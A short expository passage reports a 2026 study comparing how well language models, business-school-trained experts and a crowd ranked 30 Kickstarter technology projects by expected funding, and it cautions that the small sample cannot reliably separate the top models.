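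In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), no combination beat the best single model. Language models and people ranked 30 Kickstarter technology projects by how much money they expected each to raise, before the results were known. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking correlated at 0.74 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.45 for the best of three business-school-trained experts and 0.19 for a crowd of 346 people with management experience. Combining Gemini with the best expert was less accurate than using Gemini alone. But several versions of GPT-5 had correlations of 0.67 to 0.71, and 30 projects are too few to show reliably that Gemini is better. Someone choosing a forecaster before the results came in would have had good reason to prefer a leading model to the human crowd, but no way of knowing from this test that Gemini would come first.
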